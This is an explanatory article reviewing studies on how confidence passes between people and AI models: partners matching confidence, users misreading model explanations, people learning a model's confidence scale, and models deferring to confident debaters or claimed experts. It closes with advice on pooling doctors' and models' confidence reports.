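A rule fitted to separately collected reports can also fail when the person and the model see each other's answers. A doctor who keeps reading a model's "95%" may begin to state higher confidence even though the doctor's diagnoses have not improved. Psychologists first studied this kind of influence in pairs of people.

### Partners match their confidence

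In a 2017 experiment by Bang and colleagues, two people answered each question separately and then saw each other's answer and confidence. A computer took the more confident answer as the pair's joint decision. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) report in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* that partners' confidence became more similar than it was when people worked alone, an effect called confidence matching. Matching helped most when the partners had similar ability.

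For example, suppose Anna and Ben answer questions as a pair and choose whichever answer has the higher stated confidence. Each feels sure about half of their answers, independently of the other, and is right 90% of the time when sure and 60% when unsure. If Anna states 95% when sure and 80% when unsure, while Ben states 75% and 55%, they always choose Anna's answer and are right 75% of the time. If both use the same two numbers and toss a coin over ties, they choose the surer partner's answer and are right 82.5% of the time.

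Now suppose Ben is less skilled, and is right 70% of the time when sure and 50% when unsure. With matched numbers, the pair is right about 74% of the time, slightly less often than Anna alone. If each partner instead stated their true chance of being right, the pair would be right 77.5% of the time. Matching gives partners the same number for the same feeling of confidence, which is only useful if that feeling is equally accurate in both.

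Blanchard and colleagues then tested 105 pairs on general knowledge. Partners quickly matched each other's confidence, whether they talked or saw only each other's ratings. Closer matching predicted larger gains in accuracy only for pairs who saw just the ratings. Pairs who talked made the most accurate decisions, but matching did not explain their gains, perhaps because partners could ask each other for reasons. Blanchard and colleagues also cite evidence that the less confident partner's confidence usually rises by more than the other's falls, so a pair can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

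### A change of mind or a change of scale

Someone whose stated confidence rises from 70% to 77% may feel surer, or may just be using higher numbers. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung tried to separate the two in a 2024 study, *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, which included experiments with 29 and 59 people. Participants made visual judgments, such as which of two boxes held more dots, and rated their confidence. On most trials they then saw the answer and confidence of a supposed earlier participant, actually a computer program. One simulated participant averaged 67% confidence and another 92%, though both were right about 80% of the time. On the remaining trials, participants could look at an easier version of the picture before making a final choice. People who feel unsure tend to look again, so the researchers used these choices to measure private confidence.

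In one session, participants received no feedback and earned more for accurate confidence ratings. Their stated confidence was about 5 points higher with the confident partner. In the other, they received feedback, and whichever answer was given with more confidence counted for both partners. There, the difference was 7.5 points. These shifts are large, since participants were only about 5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Their AUROC stayed at 0.66 to 0.67 with either partner, so the partner changed how much confidence they stated but not how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

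When the more confident answer counted for both, people seem mostly to have changed the confidence they stated rather than how sure they felt. At the same stated confidence, they looked again more often with the confident partner than with the cautious one, which suggests that they felt less sure than they claimed. Without feedback or joint decisions, their choices to look again matched their stated confidence equally well with either partner, as one would expect if they had really become more or less sure. The direct evidence for a real change is weaker, because although people looked again more often with the cautious partner in both experiments, neither difference was statistically significant. The sessions also differed in feedback, payment and decision rule at the same time, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

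Why someone's confidence shifts with their partner's hardly matters for recalibration. A curve fitted while they work with a cautious partner will be several points off once they work with a confident one.

### What people infer from a model's answer

Users often see a model's answer and explanation without a confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much of a model's confidence its explanations convey to users. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token confidence, which participants never saw. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

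Token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for participants' ratings. The ratings also had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE). On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants trusted the models too much.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions from across the range of token confidence, so GPT-3.5 answered 55% of them correctly and PaLM 2 answered 50%. Participants who expected a model to do better than that would have looked overconfident even if they were right about its usual performance. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUROC, though, because AUROC doesn't depend on the overall level of trust.

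In a further experiment, the models' explanations varied in length and opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants trusted answers more when the wording was more confident, as they should. But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than just the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation.

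Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's token confidence. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination came closer to the model's, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had no better answer to offer even when they could tell that the model's was doubtful.

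### Can people learn a model's scale?

If a model does show its confidence, people might learn from experience how reliable that confidence is. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants saw moving dots, an AI's judgment of which colour had the most, and the AI's confidence. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had been correct. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence.

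| AI's confidence | Best rule | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers use a Platt curve to describe how people learn to interpret an AI's confidence. The curve turns the AI's stated confidence into v, the chance of being right that a person reads into it. The added constant b is general trust in the AI, and the multiplier w is sensitivity to its confidence. Initially, the averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so people read 50% as about 65% and 90% as about 89%. After each trial, b and w change in proportion to the surprise, which is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. Suppose an overconfident AI states 90% and is wrong. The surprise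 is −0.89, and with the learning rate of 0.46 estimated for such errors, b falls from 0.60 to 0.19. The person now reads the AI's "50%" as 55%.

By the end, people facing the overconfident AI thought it was equally likely to be right or wrong when its stated confidence was about 66%, not far below the ideal cutoff. People found reversed confidence much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The fitted curves suggest that these people had stopped using the AI's confidence but had not learned to reverse it.

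Real models would be harder to learn from. Even the "overconfident" AI in this experiment had an AUROC of almost 1, because its confidence was nearly always higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Most language models score far lower. Feedback is also usually slower outside the laboratory, and when a developer updates the model, its users have to start learning again.

### Confidence that rubs off

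A model's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI, a conventional prediction program rather than a language model, was right 80% of the time and averaged 80% confidence, while participants were right 64% of the time.

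Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's average while they worked with it. Some of the change remained after the AI was gone, but the remaining change was not statistically significant among people who were told after each question whether they had been right. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised participants, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched.

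Participants always stated their own confidence before they saw the AI's on the same question, so the AI's influence must have carried over from earlier questions.

This change made calibration worse for most participants. During the joint stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's confidence would make them more overconfident. For example, if someone who is right 64% of the time moves from 72% confidence to 76%, their overconfidence grows from 8 points to 12. At first, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link disappeared after they worked with the AI. When the more confident answer counted as the joint decision, participants with worse calibration were in less accurate teams, though this correlation doesn't show that the AI's influence caused the lower accuracy.

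The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the change. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a study from November 2026, compared different displays of the same AI, so its evidence on this point is stronger.

In that study, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, first with feedback, then with an AI's prediction shown after each judgment, and finally alone. The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 100%. A third saw the AI's verdict without a probability.

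Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The miscalibration part of their Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041. When these participants stated 90%, the true chance was about 66% at the start and about 77% at the end, according to the study's fitted curve.

Their confidence had become less extreme overall, which suited people who were right about 70% of the time. The certainty that suits a model with 94% accuracy is far too high for them. They had not learned which cells deserved more doubt, since their discrimination improved no more than that of the other groups. The AI's caution was therefore what helped, and an overconfident AI would presumably not have had the same effect.

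The recalibrated display did not make people's calibration worse, although the income study suggested it might. This is possibly because almost half of their judgments were already within 10 points of certainty and had little room to become more extreme. The final test took place in the same session, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts. If it does, displays for training novices and for making decisions may need to show different numbers, and users should be told which kind they are looking at.

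### How models respond to other people's confidence

Much less is known about influence in the other direction, and most of the evidence comes from debates between models. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models argued about questions of cause and effect, and each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. It is unclear whether the models were responding to the stated confidence itself or to better arguments from confident opponents. Models that changed their answer often became more confident than before, and models that kept their answer were no less confident after the criticism.

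Disagreement from an independent adviser should usually lower confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), opposing advice changed a model's confidence more than the adviser's accuracy justified. That comparison used trials that hid the model's earlier answer, because models tend to stick to an answer they can see. In a debate, the earlier answer stays visible, which may explain why models there react too little to disagreement.

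The prompt in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) asks models to pay special attention to each other's confidence scores as a sign of reliability. This is poor advice if the scores are inflated, and the two models in *CRAwDAD* never stated confidence below 60%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that models may ignore or misuse even well-calibrated scores, so it trains them to use confidence scores as well as state them.

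Models also respond to who supposedly gave an answer. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes/no question. The group's answer was right half the time. On reading questions, the models followed a wrong answer 37% of the time when it came from nine "experts" and 16% when it came from nine "other models". Without any advice, they were wrong on about 11% of these questions.

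Deferring to nine experts who agree isn't obviously irrational. Their opposition shifted Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds for the answer by about 8, which would be justified if the experts were independent and each right 71% of the time. For nine other models, the corresponding accuracy is 60%. But the experiment didn't state how confident any adviser was, so it can't show whether a model would treat a hesitant expert differently from a certain one.

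A model could also judge its partner by a track record, as the participants in *Learning to Trust* did. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models in 324 simulated collaborations that spelled out the costs and the rules of the partner's behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of them, while Qwen3.8 27B did so in 57%. A common mistake was to check too much. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose a test that cost 0.30 but would save only 0.046 on average. The strongest model could clearly use evidence about a partner to rely on it sensibly, but the partners did not state their confidence. These studies did not test whether a model can learn that one doctor's "80%" is more reliable than another's.

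### Report first, then look

Suppose a doctor's evidence makes diagnosis A 70% likely and a model's separate evidence makes it 80% likely. If A and its alternative were equally likely beforehand, the two bodies of evidence together make A 90% likely. A doctor who sees the model's report first and weighs it correctly will state 90%. If a program then combines the doctor's 90% with the model's 80%, it counts the model's evidence twice and arrives at 97%.

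The doctor and the model should therefore each record an answer and a confidence before either sees the other's. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) does this with pairs of models, then records their answers and confidence again after one round of discussion. The later reports are also useful, because discussion can correct mistakes. In *CRAwDAD*, debate corrected the first model in 577 cases where it had been wrong with more than 90% confidence. But a program should not pool the later reports as if they were independent.

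Recording the doctor's confidence first keeps the model's evidence on the current case out of the doctor's report, but the doctor's use of the scale can still drift from case to case, as it did in the income study. A model that starts each case in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier ones, doesn't have this problem.

The number of AI advisers and how much they agree can both affect a person's decision. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one or more AIs that were each right 70% of the time. Small panels led to better decisions than a single AI, but larger ones brought no further gain. People relied too much on panels that largely agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. The AIs had all learned from the same data, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence than it seemed.

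A hospital that pools confidence reports from doctors and a model could fit the doctors' calibration curves to cases they handled after they began working with the model, and recheck the curves whenever the model changes. Prompt feedback on outcomes should reduce drift in the doctors' confidence, and occasional cases without the model would show how large the drift is. The hospital should also avoid a rule that picks the most confident answer, since that gives doctors a reason to raise their stated confidence to keep up with the model's.
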